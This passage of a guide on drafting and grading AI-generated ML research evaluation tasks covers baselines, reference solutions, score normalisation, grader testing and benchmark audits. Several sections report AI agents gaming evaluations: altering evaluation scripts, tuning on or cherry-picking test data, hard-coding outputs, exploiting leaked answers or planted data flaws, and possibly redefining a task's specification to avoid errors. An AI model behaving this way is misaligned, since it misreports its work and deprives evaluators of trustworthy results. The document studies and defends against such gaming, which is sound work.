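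If the other runs come out similarly, this baseline has an average error of about 3.1. A researcher could also use a much simpler baseline that ignores the curves and guesses 2.0 for every run. With nine in ten runs ending at 2.0 and the rest at 3.0, as in the earlier example, that guess has an error of 0.10. Now take a tested model that reaches 0.08, with the reference solution at 0.05 as before:

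| Baseline | Its error | Share of the gap the tested model closes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, ordinary axes | 3.1 | 99% |
| Straight line, logarithmic axes | 0.20 | 80% |
| Guess 2.0 for every run | 0.10 | 40% |

The tested model's work is identical in all three rows. Even the sensible-looking line does worse than a constant guess, so the tested model looks twice as good against the line as it does against the guess. Comparing a drafted baseline with the best constant guess takes a minute and is well worth doing.

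Repairs can also change the task's specification. The prompt in ML-AutoResearch lets GPT-5 edit the task's configuration, which includes the task description, when validation produces errors. If GPT-5 can't get the grader to handle runs that diverged, it could redefine the task to exclude them. The revised task would run without errors but leave out the runs that the laboratory wants to stop early. A check for exceptions wouldn't catch this, so someone has to compare the final version with the original question.

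### Better checks in the Kaggle-MLE Factory

*MLExpert* (Du, Shi et al., 2026) describes Kaggle-MLE Factory, a pipeline with stronger checks. It turns old Kaggle competitions into tasks, also for training, and splits the work among several AI agents.

A discovery agent starts from a list of 11,649 competitions and keeps finished ones with at least 50 teams and no more than 200 GB of data, among other criteria. After the pipeline downloads the data, an analyser agent records its structure and fields in a task specification. A generator agent uses the specification to write the data preparation and scoring code. When Kaggle hasn't released the test labels, the pipeline holds out part of the labelled data as a new test set and hides its labels. This avoids the simplest form of the HotpotQA leak, although a tested model with internet access might still find the original data.

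An executor then runs the task on the real data, and a validator agent looks for specific faults that don't raise an error. It checks whether the labels vary (if they are all the same, a constant guess gets a perfect score), whether any record appears in both the training and test data, and whether the submission format matches the specification. It also runs the scoring function. Any errors go back to the agents that built the task.

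Human reviewers checked the 160 tasks this process produced and removed six, or just under 4%, because of unresolved problems with labels or scoring. I read this as a lower bound on the fault rate, since the reviewers could remove only the faults they noticed, and Du and colleagues don't say how long the reviewers spent on each task. Competitions are also a favourable case because they come with a metric, whereas in ML-AutoResearch GPT-5 has to choose one. At 4%, about 20 of the 555 tasks in ML-AutoResearch would be faulty, and the true number is probably much higher.

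Still, for an evaluation, having a person read all 160 tasks is worth the modest effort to avoid publishing scores from the six faulty ones. *MLE-Smith* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) generates competition-style tasks from raw datasets with no human step, but those tasks are for training.

Human-reviewed tasks can also have flaws. At least two ML engineers screened every competition in *MLE-bench* (2024), checking, among other things, that the description included everything essential. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports corrections to some of the benchmark's data preparation scripts, which had leaked data or the true answers.

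### How much starter code to give

A task can come without a baseline. In *AIRS-Bench*, Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) give the tested model a problem, a dataset, a metric and the grader's code, but no solution to start from. They selected the benchmark's 20 tasks, which come from 17 papers, from about 100 they had built by hand. They argue that starting without a solution avoids biasing the tested model towards one approach and encourages original research. It also makes the task longer, because the model has to get a complete program working before it can improve anything.

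*K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open-source models, takes the opposite approach. Its generated research tasks begin with working code and a visible baseline score, so the tested model can start experimenting immediately. The specification fixes which parts of the code the tested model may edit but leaves the choice of algorithm open. The pipeline also checks that the code and grader run in the container the tested model will use, and it prompts the author model to separate measured running times from estimates. That instruction might have caught the five-hour limit in the HotpotQA task.

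AIRS-Bench's results show the drawback of giving agents no code. Only 59.3% of runs ended with a valid submission, and the rest count as zero in the average score. A low average can therefore mean poor research ideas or trouble with file formats. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, were already old when the benchmark came out, and stronger ones would probably produce valid submissions more often.

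Without a baseline, the scale also needs another zero point. Lupidi and colleagues use the worst score that any agent obtained on the task, and set 1 at the best published result:

normalised score = (φ(s) − φ(worst)) / (φ(published) − φ(worst)), where φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − optimum|

The logarithm makes each tenfold reduction in the distance from a perfect score count equally. In the loss-curve task, the optimum is an error of 0. Suppose the tested model's error is 0.08, the worst agent's is 0.20, and the reference solution's 0.05 is used as the published result. The model's normalised score is then 0.66. If someone adds an agent with an error of 0.40, the model's score rises to 0.77 even though its work hasn't changed. Using a baseline instead of the worst agent would keep the zero point fixed, but the baseline has to be sensible, as the three baselines above show.

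When a model drafts the task, running the baseline is also the easiest way to show that the data loads, that a submission in the stated format reaches the grader, and that the grader returns a number. An author model should therefore write a baseline even if the tested model never sees it. For the loss-curve task, the researcher could keep the whole script for checking and give the tested model only the lines that load the data and save the predictions. The tested model would then lose no time on file formats, and nothing in the code would suggest fitting a line to each run.

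## Obtaining a reference solution

A task with working starter code still needs a reference solution, which shows that the task can be done and sets the scale for its scores. The time and computing power used to produce the solution also give some idea of the task's difficulty.

A novel task may have no existing solution, even an unpublished one. The easiest way to get one is to ask the author model to solve the task it has just written. If it succeeds, the task is possible and the grader accepts at least one good submission. But the solution shows only what that model can do, and it may favour methods the model already knows. For example, if the author model gets the loss-curve error down to 0.08 and there is no earlier solution to compare against, the researcher can't tell that 0.05 is achievable.

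This approach also fails on tasks too hard for current models, where a reference is most needed. Cai and colleagues could use GPT-5's best attempt as the reference on most of their tasks, but not on the 195 where the model never beat the baseline.

### Taking the solution from a paper

When a task comes from a paper, the paper supplies the solution. EXP-Bench relied on this, as did *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 20 tasks on language-model research from 14 papers. The tasks include designing a reward function and finding a way to clean raw web text. Wu and colleagues removed the central idea and the commit history from each repository and kept the rest working.

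Thirteen annotators built the tasks and re-ran the papers' solutions to get the reference scores. Writing the workspace and evaluation code took between three days and two weeks per task, so a task can take substantial work even when a solution already exists.

The re-runs make failures easier to interpret. On four of the 20 tasks, all four tested models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2) scored zero. In ML-AutoResearch, such a result could mean that the task is hard or that it is broken. For these four tasks, a person has obtained the target result, so they are probably hard rather than broken. But re-running a paper doesn't show that its solution fits the packaged task's time limit and output format. Garikaparthi and colleagues addressed this by putting the withheld method back into the packaged task and scoring it.

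Wu and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4 a hint containing the reference method. Its average score rose from 13 to 23 points on tasks about loss functions but fell from 24 to 14 across all 20 tasks. The researchers attribute the fall to the model trying to copy methods it couldn't implement correctly. Two tasks account for about two-thirds of the fall, though, so chance may explain much of it. Claude still scored zero with the hint on at least three of the four tasks that no model had solved. Either it couldn't carry out the method, or something in the packaged task is broken.

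### Removing part of working code

Another approach is to start with code that works and delete part of it, so that the original is the answer. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, calls this *controlled degradation*. The pipeline produces training tasks, and for ML code it works roughly like this:

1. It pairs a dataset with a repository that really uses it and fixes the versions of both. A small training or inference run confirms that the data reach the model and that the metric can be computed.
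2. It analyses the code to choose a substantive computation to remove, such as the loss calculation or the model update. It leaves the interfaces and the surrounding code in place.
3. It keeps the original code and a patch that restores it in a private area, and uses them to check that the removal is reversible.
4. It writes the instructions from the public files alone, without access to the private answers.
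5. It searches installed packages and caches for leftover copies of the removed code.

Removing different parts of the same repository gives several distinct tasks. The fourth step guards well against the hints described earlier, since an author model that hasn't seen the solution can't copy a sentence from it into the specification. The fifth is necessary because copies turn up in unexpected places. In their work on coding tasks, the Sage team saw an agent reach task-related repository content through packages that the test harness had installed.

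In the loss-curve task, the researcher could take the script from the old notebook and replace its main function with a stub:

```python
def predict_final_loss(curves, runs):
    """Return one predicted final loss for each held-out run."""
    raise NotImplementedError
```

If the original function was called `fit_runs_by_schedule`, the researcher has to rename it.

Restoring the original code and scoring it gives very strong evidence that the task is possible exactly as packaged. The resulting score is weaker evidence about the scale, because the original code may have been mediocre. It may also provide little evidence about difficulty if the surrounding code leaves only one sensible way to fill the gap. If the repository is public, the tested model may have memorized the missing lines, so the approach suits a laboratory's private code better.

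### Using results from people

Competition tasks come with human scores. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala et al., 2026), a study of task difficulty, turned each MLE-bench competition it used into three pass-or-fail tests: making a valid submission, beating the leaderboard median, and winning any medal. These thresholds give a rough scale without a reference solution.

A leaderboard shows that people reached a score on the competition's own test set in the weeks the organisers allowed. But it contains no code, so nobody can run the winning entry through the new harness. *InnoGym* (2025) recovers some of the missing methods. For competitions at academic venues, its team searched for papers that cite the organisers' paper, then used OpenAI's Codex to condense each method into a summary and pseudocode. The team made these to judge how novel a submission is, but a task author could use them as a starting point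 for a reference solution.

A novel task has no leaderboard to take a reference solution from, so the remaining option is to pay an expert to write one. If the expert succeeds using the prompt alone, this shows that a person can do the task and that the grader accepts a solution written independently of the author model. The attempt also gives a human completion time. The main drawback is cost. The quality of the solution also depends on the time allowed, and an eight-hour attempt may be far from the best possible solution. The researcher who posed the question might produce a better reference for less money, but their completion time would be a poor guide to how long a newcomer needs.

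### Keeping the best of many model attempts

Evaluators can also run several models many times and keep the best submission. This gives a stronger reference than a single draft by the author model and takes little human time, but the best score can mislead in two ways.

When a researcher picks the best of many attempts as the reference, its measured score may be partly luck. Suppose that 256 attempts at the loss-curve task all have a true error of 0.08, and that the choice of held-out runs shifts each measured error independently, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 256 would then have a measured error of about 0.052 on average, so the reference would look much better than it is. To avoid this, the researcher can pick the best attempt on one set of held-out runs and measure its error on another.

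Another risk is cheating. The answers in the HotpotQA task were public, so the winning attempt would probably have copied them, making the reference score perfect. Someone therefore has to read the winning code before using it.

If the tested model is one of those competing to produce the reference solution, its score partly measures how close its typical attempt comes to its best.

### Turning errors into scores

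Evaluators often report the share of the gap closed as a normalised score, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the reference:

normalised score = (baseline error − submission error) / (baseline error − reference error)

With a baseline of 0.20, the author model's reference of 0.08 and a submission of 0.11, the score is 0.09 / 0.12 = 0.75. The same submission gets very different scores with other references:

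| Reference | Its error | Score of a submission with error 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictions | 0 | 0.45 |
| Researcher's notebook | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Author model's solution | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| A weak solution by the author model | 0.14 | 1.50 |

Using 0.08 when 0.05 is achievable multiplies every submission's score by 0.15 / 0.12, or 1.25. With the weak solution, the factor is 2.5.

On a single task, this inflation doesn't change which model ranks first. It can when evaluators average over tasks. Suppose two tasks both have a baseline of 0.20 and a good reference of 0.05. Model A has errors of 0.08 and 0.17, while model B has 0.14 on both. If the second task's reference is a weak one of 0.14, the winner changes:

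| | Task 1 | Task 2, good reference | Average | Task 2, weak reference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The score also depends on the baseline. If the baseline were the constant guess (error 0.10) and the reference error were 0.08, the submission with error 0.11 would score −0.5 instead of 0.75.

Benchmarks differ in how far a model can score above the reference solution. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) assigns a score of 1 to the best result known to be attainable, which comes from either the strongest recorded solution or an oracle (typically a method with access to information that the tested model lacks). The tested model may be unable to match an oracle's score, as is probably true of perfect predictions in the loss-curve task.

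Wu and colleagues set their reference at about 80 points. Their best model averaged only 24, but at least one model scored above 80 on five of the 20 tasks, so models can outperform even a published solution. *MLS-Bench* (2026) leaves more room above the reference by assigning a score of 0.5 to the strongest established method its team could reproduce. *JANUS* (2026) adopts the same scale and, for metrics with no upper limit, specifies an S-shaped curve, so that further gains above the reference add less and less to the score.

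For AI-drafted tasks, evaluators should not cap scores at 1, because a score above 1 is often the first sign of a weak reference. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a scale of this kind, whose developers replaced the upper reference as stronger models appeared. It notes that aggregate scores are directly comparable only under the same set of references. In the loss-curve task, replacing the reference error of 0.08 with 0.05 would lower an old score from 0.75 to 0.60, so evaluators should publish the raw errors too.

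### Estimating how long a person would take

METR generally gives people the same instructions as the models and takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times. It thinks this probably overestimates how long an expert would take, because a professional who does similar work every day has much more context. A reference solution written by a model doesn't show how long a person would take, so some evaluators have asked models to estimate that time.

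WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual ML tasks, uses models to estimate how long the tasks take humans, because paying people to attempt them was too expensive. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 estimated how long a median AI researcher without AI help would need to reach each of five scores, from 25% to 95%. The prompt described the task, the hardware and the researcher's tools, and included earlier model-written submissions with their scores. Each tested model's time horizon was then calculated by fitting a logistic curve to its passes and failures. Time horizons rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every 4.8 months.

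The absolute times are doubtful. The four models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator estimated times for three tasks before seeing the models' answers, and these estimates were lower than the models' by a factor of three at the 25% score and eight at 95%. Correcting for this difference shortens the time horizons by a factor of three to eight but only lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months. The trend is more reliable because multiplying every estimate by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between two horizons.

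Another check compared models' horizons at high and low score thresholds. These would be similar if human time captured difficulty for models, but the high thresholds gave shorter horizons. Nobody has timed people on these tasks, so it is hard to tell how much of this discrepancy comes from bad estimates of human time.

Some other tasks do have recorded human times. Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate times for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. The models got the order of the tasks roughly right but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software issues, their estimates were too close together to separate the longer tasks well.

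METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of 34 staff estimates, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. METR cites lower correlations that Anthropic reported for software tasks, 0.46–0.48 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.67 for people. But the staff figures were also estimates, so the model may share the staff's biases.

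Consistent estimates aren't much reassurance either. In *AgentTime* (2026), changing "a skilled human professional" to "a human expert" moved two recent models' estimates by only about 3%, but the estimates could still all be too high.

Liu and colleagues propose inferring human time from how often models succeed. They model the chance of success as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. On METR's tasks, the logarithm of human time rises roughly in a straight line with b, and each extra unit of b means about 2.26 times as long. A task three units harder than a one-hour task should therefore take a person about 11.5 hours. On Cybench, 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded time, although Liu and colleagues left out tasks that no model had solved.

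For a newly drafted task, this method assumes that models find the same things hard as people do, which human baselines should help test. If people finish a task in an hour but models nearly always fail it, the method will classify it as long. It will also classify a short task as long if the grader rejects most good submissions. Timing a few people on a sample of the generated tasks would expose both mistakes.

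## Writing the grader and testing it before use

In many coding tasks, the grader is a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare its output with a known answer. A research task rarely has a single right output. In the loss-curve task, an error of 0.08 is better than one of 0.09 only if both come from the same data, metric and computing budget, and the difference is larger than chance would produce.

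### What a grader for ML research has to do

The grader needs data that the tested model can't see, and the model shouldn't report its own score. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 12 tasks from five scientific benchmarks, with each paper's code and data as released. On five of the tasks, the agent inflated its score by reporting results on only a favourable part of the test set, tuning on test data, altering the evaluation script, or hard-coding the final outputs. The researchers don't attribute this to bad intent, because released research repositories often lack a clear metric or a fixed data split.

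Zhong and colleagues then fixed the splits, moved the test data out of the agent's reach, and had a separate agent score the first one's submissions. An auditing agent read the logs and flagged no run in the main experiment, which covered 25 tasks. This result is fairly credible because auditors from three model families had caught every known case of cheating in the pilot. However, preparing the tasks this way took what they call "substantial human effort".

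The grader also has to fix the metric, whether higher or lower is better, and anything else that would make two scores incomparable if it varied. For prediction tasks, the pipeline in *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* fixes the data split and output format. For tasks that involve training a model, it fixes the base model, the permitted training material and the program that starts the evaluation. If the base model weren't fixed, a tested model could download a stronger base model and get a better score without improving the training method.

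Small interface details can also cause grading errors. In ML-AutoResearch, a grader for a table of predictions must print a single JSON object (a standard text format for data) and nothing else, so one stray progress message would invalidate every submission. When the tested model submits a trained model, the harness that Cai and colleagues use grades the first settings file it finds in the workspace, so it could score the baseline by mistake if the baseline left such a file behind.

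Random variation affects some tasks more than others. A loss-curve submission is a table, so grading it twice gives the same number. If the tested model submits training code, the grader has to run it, and the result depends on the random seed. Suppose the pass mark is an error of 0.08, and a submission averages 0.075 with a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds. It should pass, but a single run fails it 31% of the time. Averaging over four seeds reduces this to 16%, and over 16 seeds to 2%. A continuous score avoids the sharp cut-off but is just as noisy.

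A pass mark can give different verdicts on the same trained network. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in grid worlds, re-evaluated 30 trained networks with the same weights but new random seeds for the test episodes. The verdict on whether the network had learned the task changed for eight of them. Retraining adds more variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when only the training seed changed, results varied about twice as much as the usual error bars imply.

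The tested model's attempts at a task also vary. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that a benchmark score based on one run per task moved by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. Grading one submission many times doesn't remove this variation, so evaluators also need several attempts per task.

The test harness has to enforce compute limits itself, because a tested model may exceed a limit that appears only in the specification. Many methods improve with more training, so a poor method trained for ten hours can beat a good method trained for one. Zhong and colleagues gave every run eight GPUs and stopped it after 12 hours.

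Finally, the grader has to accept any valid method. *ASCEND* (2026), which describes an agent for running jobs on computing clusters, reports a grader that failed to do this. The grader's first version passed all 10 of ASCEND's submissions but only six of 10 from a general-purpose agent using the same model. ASCEND wrote structured job files with every path spelled out, while the other agent wrote shell scripts that built the same paths from variables. The team made five corrections to the grader, each removing a penalty on shell scripts, and ASCEND then had no measurable advantage.

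The team then tried the corrected grader on 11 submissions known to be bad and six known to be good. It rejected all the bad ones and accepted all but one of the good ones, a README file that described forbidden actions in prose.

### How drafted graders go wrong

Here is a plausible first draft of a grader for the loss-curve task:

```python
import json, sys
import numpy as np
import pandas as pd

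sub = pd.read_csv(sys.argv[1])     # run_id, final_loss (predicted)
truth = pd.read_csv("truth.csv")   # run_id, final_loss for the 50 held-out runs

m = sub.merge(truth, on="run_id", suffixes=("_pred", "_true"))
error = (m.final_loss_pred - m.final_loss_true).abs().mean()
print(json.dumps({"error": error}))
```

The grader computes the correct error for the baseline and the reference solution, so it would pass a quick trial. But `merge` keeps only the runs that appear in both tables, and `mean` skips blanks. A tested model could therefore submit one prediction, for an obviously healthy run, and get an error close to 0. It could also lower its average error by accident, if its script crashed on the five runs that went wrong and left them out.

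This grader is too broad, since it gives good scores to submissions that don't do the task. Two lines before the merge fix it:

```python
assert sorted(sub.run_id) == sorted(truth.run_id)  # every run exactly once
assert np.isfinite(sub.final_loss).all()           # no blanks or infinities
```

An author model can also make the grader too narrow. The grader might require rows in the same order as `truth.csv`, or search the tested model's script for a call to a curve-fitting function because the reference solution has one. A tested model that trained a small neural network instead would fail, even if its predictions were good.

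A grader with perfect scoring code can still be useless if the answers leak through the data files. MLE-bench's preparation scripts, which cut test sets out of labelled training data, have to separate what the tested model may see from what it may not. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* describes four competitions in which a script got this wrong:

- In a chemistry competition, the tested model has to predict magnetic interactions between atoms, which depend on the molecule's shape. Kaggle supplied the 3D structures of all the molecules, but the script supplied them only for the training molecules.
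- In a competition on outlining structures in kidney images, the script copied the files containing the correct outlines into the public test folder.
- In a competition on locating smartphones from satellite signals, the script deleted the table of true positions. It left in the log from the high-precision receiver that the table had been calculated from.
- In a gesture-recognition competition, the script used a labelled training archive as the test set without changing it, so every test sample came with its answer.

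The missing structures could make the chemistry task impossible, and the other three bugs let a tested model read the answers. The corrections changed only the files that the tested model receives, not the data splits or hidden answers.

All three leaks occurred because the scripts took labelled material and removed too little of it, or nothing. It is safer to start with an empty folder and add only the files that a competitor should have. For gestures, the script also has to check the contents of each file, because the labels are stored with the data. The corrected version empties the label field in each sample, then reopens the finished archive to check that every label is gone.

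MLE-bench's maintainers had documented all four bugs but put off fixing them because the fixes would have invalidated scores already on the leaderboard. This is a good reason to look for such bugs before anyone publishes a result.

### Veritas: graders written without a reference solution

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model can write *verifiers*, graders that return only pass or fail. The model writing the verifier, usually the open-weight GLM-5.2, is given the task statement and the starting environment, but never a reference solution or anyone's attempt at the task.

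The three things Veritas adds to an ordinary coding agent include a list of the evidence the verifier will have when it runs, such as the files that the tested model leaves behind. If both the final state and the tested model's log bear on a requirement, the verifier goes by the final state, because a model can write that it has done something without doing it. Veritas also adds a library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking. It consults the library only when the verifier can read the log, so the library was not used for the terminal and scientific tasks closest to ML research.

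The third is a list of nine principles for writing verifiers. For example, a verifier should check results and ignore implementation details that the task leaves open. A solution that does nothing must fail, and each comparison should be as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong solutions.

After the author model writes a verifier, the pipeline runs a quick test. If the verifier crashes or accepts something known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting environment, the author model gets one chance to rewrite the verifier. The new version replaces the old one only if it passes the same test.

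To measure quality, Zhang and colleagues built submissions from the reference solution of each task. On the terminal and scientific tasks, these included the reference itself, an attempt that does nothing, a reference script cut short, and an output with one fault, such as a number multiplied by 1.1. They used the benchmark's official verdict on each submission as the correct label, after checking by hand the cases where that verdict looked wrong. They then calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

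κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 122 of the 189 submissions were wrong. A verifier that rejected everything would therefore agree with 65% of the labels, but its kappa would be 0. A missing verdict counts as an error. With GLM-5.2 as the author model throughout, the results were:

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary coding agents |
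|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Veritas's leads are small. Two runs of the same Claude Code set-up on τ²-bench differed by 0.08, as much as the largest lead in the table, so any single lead could be due to run-to-run variation. Veritas's lead on all four benchmarks is stronger evidence that it works better. But when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the author model, OpenAI's coding agent did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks with usable results.

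The kinds of error matter more to a task author than the ranking. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers rejected the do-nothing attempt on 97% of tasks and rejected 89% of the incomplete or damaged solutions. But they were too strict with the reference solutions, accepting only 45%. Missing verdicts explain little of that low rate, since only seven of the 189 submissions lacked one. The human-written verifiers for these benchmarks tended to be too lenient.

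A grader that is too strict is easier to catch than one that is too lenient, because the researcher can run the reference solution and see the grader reject it. But if the author model then loosens the grader just enough to accept the reference solution, the grader may still reject every other good method.

Two of the tasks show how much an author model can check without the answers. In one, the tested model writes a program that finds damage on a plate from ultrasonic signals, but the author model has recordings only of a healthy plate. An ordinary coding agent wrote a verifier that checked only whether the program returned a valid position, so a placeholder that always answered "the centre" passed. Veritas altered the signals to imitate damage at three known points and required each answer to be within 3 cm of the true point. The centre is 5.7 cm from all three, so the placeholder failed,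 while the reference solution passed. A loss-curve grader could test submitted code the same way, on artificial curves whose final losses are known.

The other task asks for the positions of an unnamed feature in six protein sequences. One coding agent's verifier calculated its own answers using a rule guessed from the examples, and required an exact match. The rule was wrong, so the verifier rejected the reference solution. Veritas's verifier checked only the format and whether each position held the right type of amino acid. It accepted the reference solution but would also accept many wrong answers. Better prompting can't solve this problem, because a grader needs the true values to score predictions, and in the loss-curve task those have to come from the laboratory's logs.

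### Making the author model supply test cases

An author model can write both the grader and the submissions used to test it. Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, used Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model from Meta, to write training tasks for tool-using agents. The model explored an environment, such as a shop's order system, and then wrote an instruction, a verification function, one example solution and three failure cases. The pipeline kept a task only if the function accepted the solution and rejected all three failure cases.

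When the function only had to run, 47.7% of drafts passed. Requiring the example solution to pass lowered this to 9.5%, and adding the failure cases lowered it to 5.2%. A current model would presumably do much better.

For each set of checks, one of the researchers read 50 attempts at the tasks that survived. Requiring each task to have a passing solution removed many impossible tasks, but it increased the share of attempts that got credit without doing what the instruction asked.

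A pipeline that tests its graders only on reference solutions can end up with a higher proportion of bad graders than it started with, because a grader that accepts everything also accepts the reference solution. Suppose 10 of 100 drafted graders accept everything, and only 10 of the other 90 come with a reference solution that passes. The graders that accept everything make up 10% of the drafts but half of the 20 that the pipeline keeps.

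After the failure cases were added, none of the 50 attempts received undeserved credit, although a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of up to about 6%. Many attempts still failed because the instruction left something out. For example, an instruction might ask the agent to return "one of my latest orders" without specifying which. The example solution can't reveal this omission because the model wrote it with a specific order already chosen.

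The same weakness would affect an ML grader. If the author model misunderstands the metric, its grader, solution and failure cases may all contain the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues required only one correct solution, so their checks also couldn't show whether the function would accept a different method. At least one test solution should come from a person or model that has seen only the specification.

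### Eight tests before use

The following tests run roughly from cheapest to most expensive. After any repair, the researcher should start again from the top.

| Test | What should happen | What a failure can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty submission | The grader rejects it with a clear message | Credit for doing nothing |
| 2. Constant prediction | It scores no better than the baseline | A weak baseline, or labels that are all the same |
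| 3. Baseline | Its normalised score is 0 | Broken file paths or a reversed metric |
| 4. Reference solution | Its normalised score is 1, within the limits | An impossible task or a grader that is too narrow |
| 5. A correct solution by another method | It scores about as well as its quality deserves | A grader tied to the reference |
| 6. A deliberately wrong solution | It scores badly | A grader that is too broad |
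| 7. Repeated seeds | Scores vary much less than the gap between baseline and reference | Results that depend on luck |
| 8. An agent asked to find unintended routes | It finds no high score that bypasses the research | Leaks and shortcuts |

The loss-curve task fails the second test because the constant guess of 2.0 beats the drafted baseline. With the author model's reference of 0.08, the guess gets a normalised score of 0.83. The researcher should make the constant guess the new baseline, but the scores below keep the old scale to match the earlier examples.

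A good sixth test is to submit the reference solution's predictions attached to the wrong runs. The file has the right format and plausible numbers, so only a grader that matches predictions to runs correctly will score it badly. The researcher should also submit the reference predictions with the correct labels but in a different row order, which shouldn't change the score. Another useful wrong submission is one that leaves out the difficult runs, because it would expose the faulty merge in the first draft of the grader.

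The loss-curve task has one more fault, which most of these tests miss. Suppose the 200 runs cover 40 configurations (combinations of settings), each trained with five random seeds. The author model chooses the 50 held-out runs at random, so nearly all of them share a configuration with a finished run among the other 150. The run names, such as `cfg17_seed3`, show which runs have the same configuration.

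A tested model can ignore the loss curves and predict the average final loss of the finished runs with the same configuration. If seeds make little difference, this lookup might have an error of 0.02. Its normalised score is then (0.20 − 0.02) / (0.20 − 0.08) = 1.5, or 1.2 with the notebook's reference of 0.05. The laboratory would learn nothing useful, because it wants to predict final losses for new configurations, which have no finished runs to copy from.

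The empty file, the baseline, the reference and the deliberately wrong solution all behave as they should, so they don't reveal the flaw. Repeating the random split doesn't reveal it either, because every random split has it. The eighth test is designed to catch it. An agent told to get a high score by any route would probably notice the run names and try the lookup.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that agents readily find such shortcuts. The study gave seven AI agents three artificial prediction tasks with planted flaws. One task had the same flaw as the loss-curve split. Each value was the sum of a part predictable from the features, an offset specific to the data source, and noise. The same sources appeared in the training and test data, so an agent could look up the offset. AI judges classified 82.5% of the final solutions to this task as exploiting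 the flaw.

Adding a warning to the specification wouldn't be enough to fix this. Across the three tasks, telling agents to avoid such shortcuts reduced the rate only from 60% to 54%. Removing the run names wouldn't be enough either. Another of the tasks had no identifiers, but its test data contained near-copies of training examples, and the judges found exploitation in 72.5% of cases. In the loss-curve task, runs of the same configuration probably have similar early curves, so a tested model could match them without the names.

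The right fix is to split the data by configuration, holding out all five runs of ten configurations and training on the other 30. The researcher can then rerun the lookup to check that it has lost its advantage. Prasad and colleagues used this kind of comparison to confirm their judges' verdicts. In the two tasks with numerical targets, solutions judged to be exploiting a flaw had a median error 1.005 higher on fresh data without the flaw, compared with 0.012 higher for the others.

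Splitting by configuration leaves fewer independent cases. If four of the 40 configurations go wrong, a random held-out set of ten will include none of them about 30% of the time, even though their runs are the ones the laboratory most wants to predict. The researcher should therefore make sure the held-out set includes at least one of the four. The baseline and reference also need new scores, because their old errors were measured on the faulty split.

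## Finding the bugs that remain, by automated audit and expert review

The eight tests check how a grader treats chosen submissions, but they provide little evidence about whether the specification, the reference solution and the grader describe the same task. In an *audit*, a model, a person or both look for faults of this kind in the finished task. To judge the fault rate an audit finds in AI-drafted tasks, a researcher needs to know how often tasks made by people are faulty.

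### How faulty are tasks that people made?

In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to clean up SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real software issues. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI published a second review, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, in February 2026. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and 59.4% of those tasks had a serious fault. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the tasks, was tests that required details the description didn't specify. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

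The 138 tasks were among the hardest in the set, so 59.4% overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 flawed tasks, which is 16% of the 500 even if the other 362 have no flaws. Because OpenAI selected tasks that a model had failed, its review was unlikely to find graders that accept wrong solutions.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The true share could be higher,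 because the 445 tasks that the filter passed did not get this closer review.

The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. Engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

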